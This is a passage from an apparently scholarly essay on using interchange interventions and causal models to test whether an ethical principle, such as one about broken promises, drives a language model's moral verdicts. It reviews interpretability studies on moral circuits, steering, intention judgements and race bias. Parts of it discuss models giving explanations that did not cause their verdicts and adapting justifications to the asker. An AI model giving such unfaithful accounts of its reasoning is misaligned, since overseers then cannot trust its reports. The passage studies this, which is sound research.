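3. It starts a group with the inputs that match most often and adds others until the group's average would fall below the minimum.
4. The causal model with the largest group keeps it, and the search starts again on the remaining inputs.

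They also tried this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)". When they required an IIA of 100 per cent, the single models covered half the inputs or fewer, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent, single models already covered every input, so combining them brought no gain. The results for addition followed a similar pattern.

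The promise example shows the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Suppose 60 per cent of the stories are about friends and 40 per cent about work, with the eight kinds of case equally common in both. In stories about friends, the site carries D. In stories about work, it carries only P, so excuses don't affect the verdict. D then gives the wrong prediction when the source is an excused breach at work and the base has no theft, which happens in 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 5 per cent of pairs. The researcher can claim D for all stories with 95 per cent accuracy, or D for only the stories about friends with 100 per cent accuracy. A combined model, with D for friends and P for work, covers all the stories with 100 per cent accuracy. It also shows that excuses have no effect at work, which can't be seen from the 95 per cent figure alone.

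The stricter score in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* allowed no failed swaps. Pîslar and colleagues consider that too rigid, and their version is more useful for noisy stories, but it forms the groups by looking at which swaps succeeded. With 64 inputs, or the 1,000 in the addition task, the groups can be lists. Nobody can list every story about a promise, so each group needs a description, such as "stories about work", that researchers can also use to sort new stories. They should then test the description on stories that weren't used to form the groups. Without that test, they could keep dividing the stories until each had its own causal model, and such a set of models would fit any network.

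### Predicting verdicts on unfamiliar cases

A located variable is most useful if it helps predict what the network will do on inputs unlike those in the search. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a network from Meta. They used five tasks:

- working out who receives an object in a sentence with two names
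- judging whether a price lies between two limits
- recalling facts about things such as cities
- answering multiple-choice exam questions
- following an instruction

Each task had two unfamiliar versions, made for example by adding typing errors, rewording the question or changing the language. These changes were chosen because they made the network less accurate. The aim was to predict which of its answers would be right.

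Their best method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to forecast whether the network will answer a new input correctly. The new input is the source, and the bases are familiar inputs that the network answered correctly. The researcher copies the value of the located variable from the new input into each base and checks whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. If it usually does, the network is probably handling the new input the same way it handles familiar ones, so the researcher predicts that its answer is right.

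They compared this with two common methods. One uses the network's confidence, which is the probability it gives to its own answer. The other trains a probe on hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones. The scores below are AUC-ROC values, which measure the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Task and change | Network's accuracy | Confidence (best version) | Probe at the last token | Counterfactual simulation |
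|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names, new language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalled facts, different worked examples | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 unfamiliar settings, and Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. On familiar inputs the gap was much smaller, and confidence did slightly better on the exam questions. But performance on familiar inputs is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. On the task with two names, the probe scored 0.822 on familiar sentences and 0.444 on reworded ones, which is worse than guessing.

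Huang and colleagues also found that sites with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but some sites in early layers had a high IIA and predicted it badly. They think the network computes the variables at those sites whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. They suggest that when two sites have similar IIA, researchers might prefer the one that predicts behaviour better. Even then, more than one explanation may remain.

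The gains were large for names and prices, where researchers know the steps well, and small for exam questions, which have little in common except their format. Stories about promises probably fall somewhere in between, so I expect a gain, but a smaller one than for names and prices.

To run the equivalent test on the promise principle, the researcher keeps the site, the causal model and the predictions fixed and changes what the principle treats as irrelevant. The topic could change to promises between companies, or between a doctor and a patient. The wording could leave out the word "promise". The source could be in Swahili and the base in English. The agent and the person let down could trade places, or the network itself could have made the promise.

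The verdict on a new story without theft implies a value for D. If the network answers "wrong", copying the site's state from the new story into familiar bases without theft should make their verdicts "wrong" too. If those verdicts are "permissible" instead, the network probably reached the new verdict in some other way. The researcher then knows that the rule no longer applies to the new story, even if its verdict matches the principle.

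In Sauter and Schirmer's moral dilemmas, the networks that kept most strictly to the rules in the plain versions shifted about as much as the others when the context changed. A network's high score on plain stories may therefore be weak evidence of how well it will keep to a principle when a role changes.

### Error or exception

Suppose the network outputs "permissible" for a story in which someone breaks a promise to a child without an excuse. It may have misapplied the promise principle, or it may be following a principle that makes an exception for children. Calling the answer an error means preferring a simpler rule to one that fits every output, as with the network that breaks the comparing rule on one input. Geiger and colleagues think we need the same preference before we can say that an internal state misrepresents something.

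Saul Kripke raised a deeper version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, she should have answered 5. All her past sums fit both rules, and any instruction she gave herself about how to add could be reinterpreted in the same way.

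Kripke had two main objections to the obvious reply that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to take in. She is also disposed to make mistakes, and if her rule were whatever she would answer, none of her answers could be mistaken.

A deviant promise rule is just as easy to write. Let Q equal D for promises made before 2030 and 0 for all later ones. If every test story is set in the present, Q and D get the same score. A researcher who thinks of Q can write a story set in 2035, or check whether changing the date changes the value at the site. Nobody can do this for every deviant rule, because there are infinitely many.

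Having access to a network's internals doesn't fully answer Kripke. He pointed out that a machine can break down, and that its physical states don't determine which of its outputs are breakdowns. People normally decide that by what the designer intended. But nobody designed the individual steps of a trained network, and the developer's intentions may have had little effect on them.

The problem is more manageable, though, when we test a stated principle, because the principle supplies a standard. Calling the child's case "permissible" is an error by that standard, whatever happened inside the network. The remaining question is whether the error arose because the usual process received a wrong value or because the network did something else.

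Swaps can help locate where the network departs from the rule. The researcher first copies the site's state from the story about the child into familiar bases to see which value of D it carries. The researcher then copies D = 1 from a clear breach into the story about the child. If the site carried 0 and the second swap changes the verdict to "wrong", the later layers follow the rule and the network failed to detect the breach. If the site carried 1, the network departed from the rule after the site. Alpaca's mistakes about prices may have been partly of this second kind.

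Neither result settles whether the misreading is a slip. A network that classifies every promise to a child as not binding has, in effect, a different variable from D. The best evidence would come from new stories, say 100 with varied wording about unexcused breaches of promises to children. If the network answers "permissible" in 90 of them, any accurate statement of its rule must include an exception for promises to children. If it does so in only two, the first case was probably a slip.

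Self-correction is weaker evidence. If the researcher asks the network to reconsider and it changes its verdict to "wrong", that would suggest that it treats its first verdict as a mistake. But some networks change their answers whenever somebody questions them, so the researcher should also question correct verdicts in the same words and compare how often each kind changes.

### When the exceptions keep coming

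After finding an exception for promises to children, the researcher may find others, such as promises made as a joke, promises to rivals, and promises that the other person hoped the agent would forget. A particularist would say that the network responds to each story as a whole and that the list of exceptions only records its responses. Adding a clause for each exception makes the principle longer without making it better at predicting the network's verdict on the next story.

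A generalist can answer that one condition may explain a long list of exceptions. Perhaps nobody was relying on the promise in any of them, and a properly hedged principle would have required reliance from the start. The researcher can test this by looking for a single site that represents whether anyone was relying on the promise and checking whether swaps there turn the exceptions on and off together. If each exception can be switched only at its own site, that condition may still summarize the verdicts well, but the network doesn't seem to use it.

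The rate at which the list of exceptions grows is also evidence. If the list has 6 exceptions after 500 stories, 7 after 1,000 and still 7 after 2,000, the generalist has a rule that is short enough to state and seems nearly complete. If it grows from 6 to 12 to 24, the particularist's description fits this network better, at least for the kinds of exception the researcher knows how to write down.

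The generalist could also answer that the promise principle has no exceptions but is sometimes outweighed by other principles. On this view, a broken promise still counts against an act even when the verdict is "permissible". The researcher can check this by changing D from 0 to 1 in the exceptional stories and measuring the log odds of "wrong". If they rise by about as much as in ordinary stories, even though the verdict stays "permissible", the breach still has its usual weight. If they don't change, something has cancelled that weight. If they fall, the breach counts in the act's favour, which is the kind of reversal that particularists say reasons can undergo.

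## What interventions on moral judgement in language models have found

Searches up to late 2026 found no study that writes an ethical principle as a causal model and tests it on a language model with interchange interventions, so the promise test is still only a proposal. But researchers have intervened on moral judgement in other ways, by copying the output of single components from one prompt to another, removing components, and pushing hidden states along chosen directions. These experiments have identified some of the parts that a moral verdict depends on. They have also shown that a part that seems specific to morality can easily turn out to respond to something broader, or to a single word.

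### Moral content, evaluation in general, or the word "morally"

A site that seems to carry D, the undefeated breach, might only encode that something in the story is bad. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, checked 14 open-weight networks (1 to 14 billion parameters) for this kind of mistake. They start from prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", which a network might complete with "justified" or "wrong". The prompt is about morality, asks for a judgement of conduct, and contains the word "morally". A component that changes the answer could be responding to any of these three features. According to Liga and colleagues, most earlier studies called a component moral because it responded differently to moral and neutral prompts, or because changing it changed a moral answer. Neither test shows which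 of the three features the component responds to.

To separate them, they wrote pairs of short phrases in which changing one to three tokens makes the phrase better or worse by some standard:

| Standard | Better (or worse) version |
|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting (or mocking) a crying child at the playground |
| Prudence | Inspecting (or forgetting) the tent before the first camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting (or avoiding) the host when you arrive at a party |
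| Aesthetics | Trimming (or hacking) the hedges in front of a historic mansion |
| Evidence | Verifying (or trusting) a surprising statistic before citing it |
| None, only a description | The harvest after a season of steady rain (or severe drought) |

Five people rated the pairs without knowing the study's hypothesis, and their ratings determined which pairs were kept. That left 227 pairs: 80 moral, 107 for the four other norms, and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the mean moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs for other norms. Each pair appeared in one prompt ending in "is morally" and another ending in "is".

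The researchers then swapped the output of one attention head at a time. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the hidden state at the current token. They ran the model on the worse phrase, replaced one head's output with its output from the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved from negative words such as "wrong" towards positive ones such as "acceptable". This is an interchange intervention with a very small site, but without a high-level model to predict what each swap should do.

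In one small Llama network, swapping a head had a larger effect on moral pairs than on descriptive ones for 442 of the 512 heads, so comparing these effects mostly measured a difference between the two sets of prompts. To identify moral heads, Liga and colleagues instead calculated each head's share of the total effect on a pair. A head's share is 5 per cent if it changes the score by 0.02 when the effects of all heads add up to 0.4, or by 0.01 when they add up to 0.2.

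In each network, they took the ten heads that had seemed most tied to morality on an older set of pairs and tested them on the new ones. When the prompt ended in "is morally", these heads carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for pairs about other norms, with a ratio of 1.00 (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally", the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs. They still carried four to five times the share of ten random heads, so they weren't simply detecting the word.

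To check whether the search might have picked the wrong heads, the researchers chose ten heads on half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, then did the same with the pairs for other norms. With "morally" in the prompt, the heads chosen on moral pairs favored moral pairs by a ratio of 1.04, and the heads chosen on other norms favored other norms by 1.01. If these networks had heads that specialised in moral judgement, the first ratio should have been clearly larger.

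The networks also depend on the ten original heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' output with its average, the preference for the better phrase fell by a median of 23 per cent on moral pairs and 28 per cent on pairs for other norms. They also tested 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark that labels everyday actions as acceptable or unacceptable. Removing the heads reduced the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

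The heads' role isn't limited to judgements of conduct. In 58 further pairs, something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads carried the same share on these pairs as on pairs about prudence or manners. They carried less on descriptive pairs about things. They may therefore represent something closer to "this is good or bad for somebody" than to "somebody acted well or badly".

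### What is left for a specifically moral principle

Heads like these would make a poor site for D. Copying their output from a story about a broken promise might change a verdict to "wrong", but so might copying it from a story in which the agent snubs a host or loses a raffle. The promise test should therefore include such sources. For example, the base could be a story in which the agent keeps a harmless promise, and the source could be the same story, except that the agent is also rude to everyone at the party. D is 0 in both, so the principle predicts "permissible". If the verdict becomes "wrong", the site carries information about bad conduct in general.

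Shared heads don't refute the principle, though. A network could compute whether a promise was broken without a grave excuse, then pass the result to the same heads that it uses for verdicts on rudeness and bad reasoning. The specifically moral part of the process would then lie earlier in the network, in whatever responds to breaches and excuses but not to bad manners. The pairs can't show whether such a variable exists, because each pair changes one detail that makes the phrase better or worse, so D and the finished verdict would always change together.

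Liga and colleagues did find some information that is specific to morality. When they asked the networks to complete "is a matter of", the highest-ranked standard matched the raters' choice in 81 to 92 per cent of prompts, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They then applied a Jacobian lens to the eight networks with up to 3 billion parameters. The lens uses a hidden state partway through a network to estimate which words the network is about to produce, and it gave them a direction associated with moral words. Removing this direction, or swapping it for another standard's direction, weakened the preference for the better version of moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent in seven of the eight networks. Preferences on pairs for other norms fell by about half as much or not at all.

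This shows that the verdict depends a little on whether the network represents a matter as moral. But keeping a promise and breaking one are both moral matters, so the category doesn't determine which is wrong. At most, the category could affect how much a breach counts once the network has detected one.

The study also used pairs that describe the same act but differ in who bears the consequences, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Across 28 combinations of network and prompt, the networks judged the version that endangers others more strongly in 11 and less strongly in none. In four Llama networks, the researchers had found a few hundred neurons (single units in the network's layers) whose removal lowered the preference on moral pairs by 5 to 9 per cent and left other pairs nearly unchanged. Removing them affected both seatbelt versions about equally,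 so these neurons seem to respond more to the situation, a child or an adult in an unsafe car, than to the moral difference between harming others and harming oneself.

These results come from short English phrases that a network completes with a good or bad word. When the researchers had the networks choose between the two versions, labelled A and B, the ten heads mattered more than every random set of heads in only about half of the networks. The researchers also gave the instruction-tuned networks plain text without their usual chat format. A chatbot that reasons through a long dilemma might rely on other parts of its network.

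### Features and neurons with moral names

The features that sparse autoencoders find in hidden states gave a clearer example of a misleading moral component. In one Llama network, Liga and colleagues found 91 features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. Their activation averaged 0.150 on the moral prompts and 0.001 on the neutral ones. When the researchers changed the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally", the average rose to 0.096. When they changed the last word of the moral prompts to "typically", the average fell to 0.007.

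The same thing happened, to varying degrees, in all 14 feature dictionaries they examined. A phrase about a harvest, with "morally" at the end, activated the features 70 to 99 per cent as strongly as a moral phrase did. Someone who saw only the moral prompts could easily have named these features "moral judgement". A researcher who tests the promise principle should therefore check that a site still works when the question contains no moral word, for instance by asking whether the act was "all right".

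This is also a reason for caution about *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which recorded neuron activity on 54 moral prompts without intervening on it. Thirty-one of the prompts were versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people by causing the death of one. A tool called Transluce listed the most active neurons for each prompt, with an AI-written description of each neuron. About 5 per cent of the listed neurons had descriptions related to ethics. The first such neuron was typically third on the list for trolley prompts and ninth for the others.

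These figures support only the claim that activity with an apparent connection to ethics is present, which is the first step towards showing that a principle drives verdicts. Dasdan and colleagues point out that a high rank doesn't establish influence on the verdict. They also note that a small share of ethics-labelled neurons doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part, since the relevant information may be spread across neurons with other descriptions.

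Their most useful contribution here is the hypothesis that incidental words in a prompt may change the verdict through the neurons associated with them. Some of the most active neurons had descriptions that matched incidental details, such as the mechanism that diverts the trolley. A researcher could test the hypothesis by copying those neurons' values between two stories that differ only in the mechanism. Any moral principle that ignores the mechanism predicts that the verdict will stay the same.

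### Steering towards a moral concern or an ethical theory

Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state, usually the same one in every case:

h_new = h + αv.

Here v is a direction and α is the strength of the push.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged the models' hidden states over about 200 scenarios involving it, then subtracted the average for scenarios involving the other foundations or breaches of ordinary social norms. They then shifted the hidden states along these directions while the models answered a standard questionnaire about moral views.

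The answers changed almost in proportion to the strength of the push in 68 of the 70 combinations of network and foundation. In a smaller test on four networks, pushing along ten sparse autoencoder features worked at least as well as the original direction in 17 of 20 combinations. These results support the claim that a direction carrying information about a moral concern can also be used to change moral answers. The graded effect is also more consistent with networks weighing concerns than with their applying an all-or-nothing rule.

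But the questionnaire measures a network's general moral views, so the results don't show how the network combines concerns in a particular case. The same pushes also shifted answers about political ideology and personal values. Yu and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a shared structure like the one psychologists find in people. It could also mean that each direction encodes a broad political or cultural outlook along with the moral concern.

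Fine-tuning changed how strongly the networks responded to steering. The instruction-tuned Qwen networks were two to four times less sensitive than the base versions, while in Llama-3.1-8B the measured slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42. Evidence about a base network may therefore not apply to a chatbot built from it.

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, tried to control whether a network reasons in utilitarian terms, about overall consequences, or in deontological terms, about duties and rules. They tested three older networks of 6 or 7 billion parameters on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They looked for attention heads that carried information about both theories and sent it to units associated with only one. To favor one theory, they then blocked the signal from these shared heads to the units for the other.

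The table shows how often, on average, the networks favored the word "utilitarianism" over "deontology" at the point where they named their perspective.

| Network | No intervention | Deontological units blocked | Utilitarian units blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 62% | 84% | 20% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Blocking the utilitarian units had the intended effect in all three networks. Blocking the deontological units made Vicuna less utilitarian than it was without intervention, although Yuan and colleagues describe this as a milder response in the intended direction.

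They then developed a more precise method. For each layer, they found a utilitarian direction u and a deontological direction d, and let a = d − u. If the user wants weights α_U and α_D, which add up to 1, the method makes the smallest change that gives the state the required reading along a:

h_new = h + (c − a·h)a / ‖a‖², where c = ln(α_D/α_U) / k.

The constant k sets the scale, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. This operation is the same as setting the state's reading along a direction to a fixed value, so the size of the change depends on the current reading. Across eleven settings, Llama's average was always within 5 percentage points of the requested weight, and Vicuna's was always within 14.

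The control is impressive, but the main measure is which theory a network's output names. The output could name deontology without the network's verdict changing. This is more likely because Yuan and colleagues selected units partly by how well their weights aligned with the output direction for words such as "deontology". They do report a human evaluation that supports the method. A more direct test would record which act the network selects in dilemmas where following a rule and producing the best consequences require different acts.

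### Why steering is weaker evidence than a swap

Liga and colleagues also tried steering, and their result shows that a change in moral verdicts is weak evidence of what the direction that caused it represents. They computed a direction from pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, with no moral pairs. Steering along it made verdicts on moral pairs more favourable in all 14 networks, and did the same for the other pairs. If they had tested only moral prompts, the direction would have looked like one for moral approval.

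The promise principle illustrates what steering would have to reveal. The table shows how many of the eight kinds of case the network would judge "wrong" if a researcher steered it hard enough to fix a variable at 1 or 0.

| What the direction carries | Pushed to 1 | Pushed to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| D, the undefeated breach | 8 | 4 |
| Only P, the broken promise | 6 | 4 |
| The finished verdict | 8 | 0 |

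If the researcher only pushes towards "wrong", pushing on D and pushing on the finished verdict have the same effect. Pushing the other way distinguishes them, because the principle implies that the four kinds of case with a theft should stay "wrong" when D changes. A direction for badness in general would behave like the finished verdict if all of the verdict depends on it. Steering can give some evidence about how a network combines its reasons, but only if the researcher reports each kind of case separately. An average shift on a questionnaire, or a change in the theory a network names, can't reveal these patterns.

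Even a perfect result in this table would leave a gap. The researcher supplied the value of D, so nothing in the experiment shows that the network sets D to 1 when somebody breaks a promise without an excuse. A swap tests this too, because the value comes from the network's own processing of the source story. (A parasite feature can still pass both tests.)

The effect of pushing a model's hidden states also needs to be compared with the effect of a random push of the same size. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an example from outside ethics. A readout trained on the hidden states at the last dozen tokens of a network's reasoning could predict quite well how decisive the network's choice of action would be. Yet pushing those states towards a particular action produced it in only 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as a random push. Swapping a few directions never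 produced the intended action, but swapping the full states did so in 20.8 per cent of cases.

### Fine-tuning and judgements of intention

Many moral principles depend on whether a harm was intentional. The Knobe effect is people's tendency to call a bad side effect intentional more readily than a good one, even when the agent's state of mind is the same. Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested three networks on 80 stories. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. Each network rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

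| Network | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning | Smallest gap after patching one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

The gap is the average rating for bad side effects minus the average for good ones. It was 3.15 among 22 people who rated some of the same stories. To patch a layer, the researchers ran a story through the network as it was before fine-tuning and copied the hidden state at that layer into the fine-tuned version. They repeated this for every layer.

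This intervention supports a causal claim about training, that the asymmetry in the ratings depends on changes fine-tuning made to the network. Raimondi and colleagues also conclude that the asymmetry is localised in a few middle and late layers, but the patch is weaker evidence for this. A hidden state contains the results of all the layers before it. Replacing it at layer 15, for example, also removes the effects of any changes fine-tuning made in layers 1 to 14, so the asymmetry could have arisen gradually over all of them.

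A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because the patched network might rate good and bad side effects fairly or might give every story a 5. Performance on four general benchmarks fell by about one percentage point or less on average, which is some evidence that the network still worked properly. However, Mistral's score on one of them, TruthfulQA, dropped from 56 to 46 per cent.

If the badness of an outcome raises the network's estimate of intention, a causal model can't treat the two as independent inputs. The causal model for a principle such as "intentional harm is wrong" would need an arrow from the outcome to intention. Without it, researchers would attribute the outcome's effect on the estimate of intention to the principle itself.

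### A weighted sum in a small network

The closest thing to a written rule comes from a small network built to predict moral choices. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained the network, which has only 104,000 parameters, on data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should save. Its input is the number of people or animals of each of 23 types in each of two outcomes, with no text. It predicts which outcome people will choose, and was right 77 per cent of the time.

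Goel and colleagues first varied the input. In 20,000 artificial scenarios, including a pregnant woman in a group made the network 12 percentage points more likely to save that group, and including a criminal made it 10 points less likely. Varying the input, like rewriting a story, shows which facts affect the choice but not how the network combines them.

They then worked out a weight for each type from the network's choices between pairs of characters. Adding up the weights in each group gives the rule of saving the group with the larger total. The network's choices matched this rule in 92.1 per cent of 350,000 test scenarios, whereas always choosing the more common answer would have matched in 77.7 per cent.

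Next, they looked for neurons that compute the rule's answer. They found 45 of the 256 neurons in one layer from which a simple classifier could recover the answer about 95 per cent of the time. Removing those neurons lowered agreement with the rule from 92.1 to 90.8 per cent, while removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. They calculated that the chosen neurons account for about 8 per cent of the agreement above the 77.7 per cent baseline.

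So the weighted sum fits the network's choices well, and the network stores the result, but removing the neurons that carry it makes little difference. Other neurons may carry copies, or the network may reach most of its choices in another way. An interchange intervention could help decide between these explanations. The high-level model would have one variable for each group's total, and the researcher would copy a group's total from one scenario into another. The network has only two layers and 46 character inputs, so a thorough search would take little compute. It would be the first real test of a weighing principle in a network trained on moral choices.

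### Race in admissions decisions

The study closest to a full interchange test concerns race, which should have no effect under most ethical principles. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, asked two small language models to admit or reject invented university applicants and to decide whether to hire job candidates. The university profiles included grades, activities, recommendation letters and a name that suggested the applicant's race. Gemma 2B admitted 26 per cent more White than Black applicants.

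Stating a principle in the prompt didn't make it govern Gemma's hiring decisions. When the researchers told Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion, its bias score rose from 8.6 to 20.3, on a scale from 0, where race never changes the decision, to 50. Some other versions of the instruction made it reject every candidate.

They then used distributed alignment search to find a site for race. For each swap, they predicted the decision the network would have made if the base applicant had the source applicant's name. The best sites reached an IIA of 74 to 85 per cent, above the baselines. Replacing every applicant's value at the site with the average over all races reduced Gemma's bias by 37 to 57 per cent.

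This is good evidence that information about race at that site influences the decisions. It also refutes the claim that a race-blind principle governs them, although changing the names had already done that. The swap adds a location for this information, but only a rough one, since Gemma's site contained 500 of the 2,048 directions in its hidden state. It also provides a way to reduce the bias, although a large part remained after the averaging.

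The site also depended on the prompt. In Gemma, the site found for admissions helped reduce bias in hiring, but rewording the admissions prompt or stating race explicitly could make the repair fail. Results for the other network, Llama 3.2 3B, generalised even less. The direction of a bias can also differ between studies. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that the networks it examined favoured Black and female candidates and penalised disabled ones. Alignment training, which teaches networks to behave as people prefer, moved their internal representations of race and gender towards higher hiring odds and their representation of disability towards lower odds.

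Nguyen and Tan considered writing a causal model of the whole decision, but it would have required arbitrary cut-offs for grades and other qualifications, so they used the network itself to generate the predictions. That was sensible for studying race, but it means the swaps can't test a rule. Race is an input, like P or H in the promise model, and a swap of race only has to reproduce the effect of changing a name. To test an admissions principle, a researcher would have to accept some cut-offs, define a variable such as "qualified" from grades and letters, and check whether copying its value between applicants changes the decisions as the principle predicts, regardless of the applicants' names.

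## Linking the principle a model states to what happens inside it

Gemma's hiring decisions became more biased when Nguyen and Tan told it not to discriminate, so a model can be given a principle in words without applying it. It can also state a principle itself without applying it. The claim that a stated principle drives a model's verdicts means different things depending on whether the principle came from the model, its developer or a researcher.

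A network asked why breaking a promise was wrong might answer that the agent had no serious excuse. This explanation of one verdict is correct if D, the undefeated breach, was 1 inside the network for that story, and if the verdict would have been different with D at 0. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, put seven questions about ethics to networks such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. One question asked what percentage of the network's difficult moral decisions fell at each of six stages of moral development. A network can give percentages without having counted anything, and the researchers sensibly declined to treat the reasons in its answers as hidden causes.

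Developers also publish principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude networks. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior", though Anthropic also warns that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it. The claim that the content shapes behaviour is about training. It implies that without the text, the network's weights and some of its verdicts would have been different. A developer can test this by training one copy of a network with the text and one without. Whether the finished network computes D is a separate question that requires swaps. The network might have learned to compute D from novels and advice columns before it trained on the document, or the document might have taught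 it many separate verdicts about promises and no general rule.

A researcher can also extract a rule from the verdicts, as Goel and colleagues did when they worked out a weight for each type of character in the Moral Machine. The researcher chooses the rule to fit those verdicts, so the fit is not evidence that the rule drives them. An extracted rule needs the same swap tests as any other stated principle.

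### Four causal graphs

Suppose a network answers "wrong" and its explanation cites a promise broken without an excuse. At least four causal graphs could lie behind this, where an arrow means that one thing affects another:

- **D → verdict and D → explanation.** The same internal variable produces both.
- **Verdict → explanation.** Something produces the answer "wrong", and the network then picks a reason from the story that fits.
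- **Third factor → verdict and explanation.** The user is obviously angry with the agent, for instance, and this affects both. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work on "moral mimicry", in which networks adapt their justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking.
- **D → written reasoning → verdict.** The network writes "she had no good excuse" before it answers, and takes the value of D from that sentence.

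Each graph predicts a result that the others don't:

| Graph | Test | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| D → verdict and explanation | Swap D in a story where the principle says the verdict should stay the same | The explanation changes and the verdict doesn't |
| Verdict → explanation | Replace the verdict in the text with its opposite, then ask for an explanation | The explanation defends the replacement |
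| Third factor → verdict and explanation | Rewrite the user's message in a neutral tone, then separately swap D | The new tone changes both, and swapping D changes neither |
| D → written reasoning → verdict | Swap D in the story while keeping the original reasoning, then change D in the reasoning | Only the second change affects the verdict |

The theft clause in the promise principle makes the first test easy to run. Suppose Sam promised to help a friend move, stayed in bed instead, and then took money from the friend's coat. The network answers "wrong" and mentions both the promise and the theft. The source is a story in which someone breaks a promise because he is driving an injured stranger to hospital, so D is 0. After the swap, the principle still predicts "wrong", because Sam stole. The explanation should now mention only the theft if D affects it directly, but should still mention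 the promise if it depends only on the verdict and the wording of the story.

The researcher then makes the same swap in a version of Sam's story without the theft, where the verdict should become "permissible". There are four possible combinations of results:

| What D affects directly | Verdict, story without theft | Explanation, story with theft |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and explanation | Becomes "permissible" | Mentions only the theft |
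| Verdict only | Becomes "permissible" | Still mentions the promise |
| Explanation only | Stays "wrong" | Mentions only the theft |
| Neither | Stays "wrong" | Still mentions the promise |

If D affects only the verdict, the network's explanation is true, but it would have been the same if the verdict had a different cause. If D affects only the explanation, the network represents the broken promise and cites it, but the breach didn't affect the verdict. In legal reasoning, a network may likewise name a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tests for this by changing the authority and checking whether the verdict changes.

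An explanation that still mentions the promise is hard to interpret, because the network can recompute D from the original words of the story while it generates the explanation. The researcher therefore has to swap every copy of D that later layers might use. If the explanation drops the promise, that is stronger evidence, provided that random swaps don't have the same effect.

### Does the written reasoning carry the answer?

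The simplest test of written reasoning is to edit it, for example by changing "she had no good excuse" to "she had a serious excuse", and let the network continue. But the edited sentence contradicts the story, and the network may react to the contradiction or to the disruption. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that such edits greatly exaggerate how much a network depends on its reasoning, because disturbing the format is enough to change its behaviour. In a comparison of partial reasoning with neutral filler text, the reasoning's content had a modest but reliable effect.

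Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with hidden-state swaps on the same problems. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open network, lists of facts about invented names and asked questions that took two to six lookups. The network had to write the result of each lookup as a numbered step. For every step, they prepared a variant in which the lookup gave a different name, so they knew which final answer should follow. They then either replaced the name in the text or left the text unchanged and replaced the hidden states at that step's words with those from the variant.

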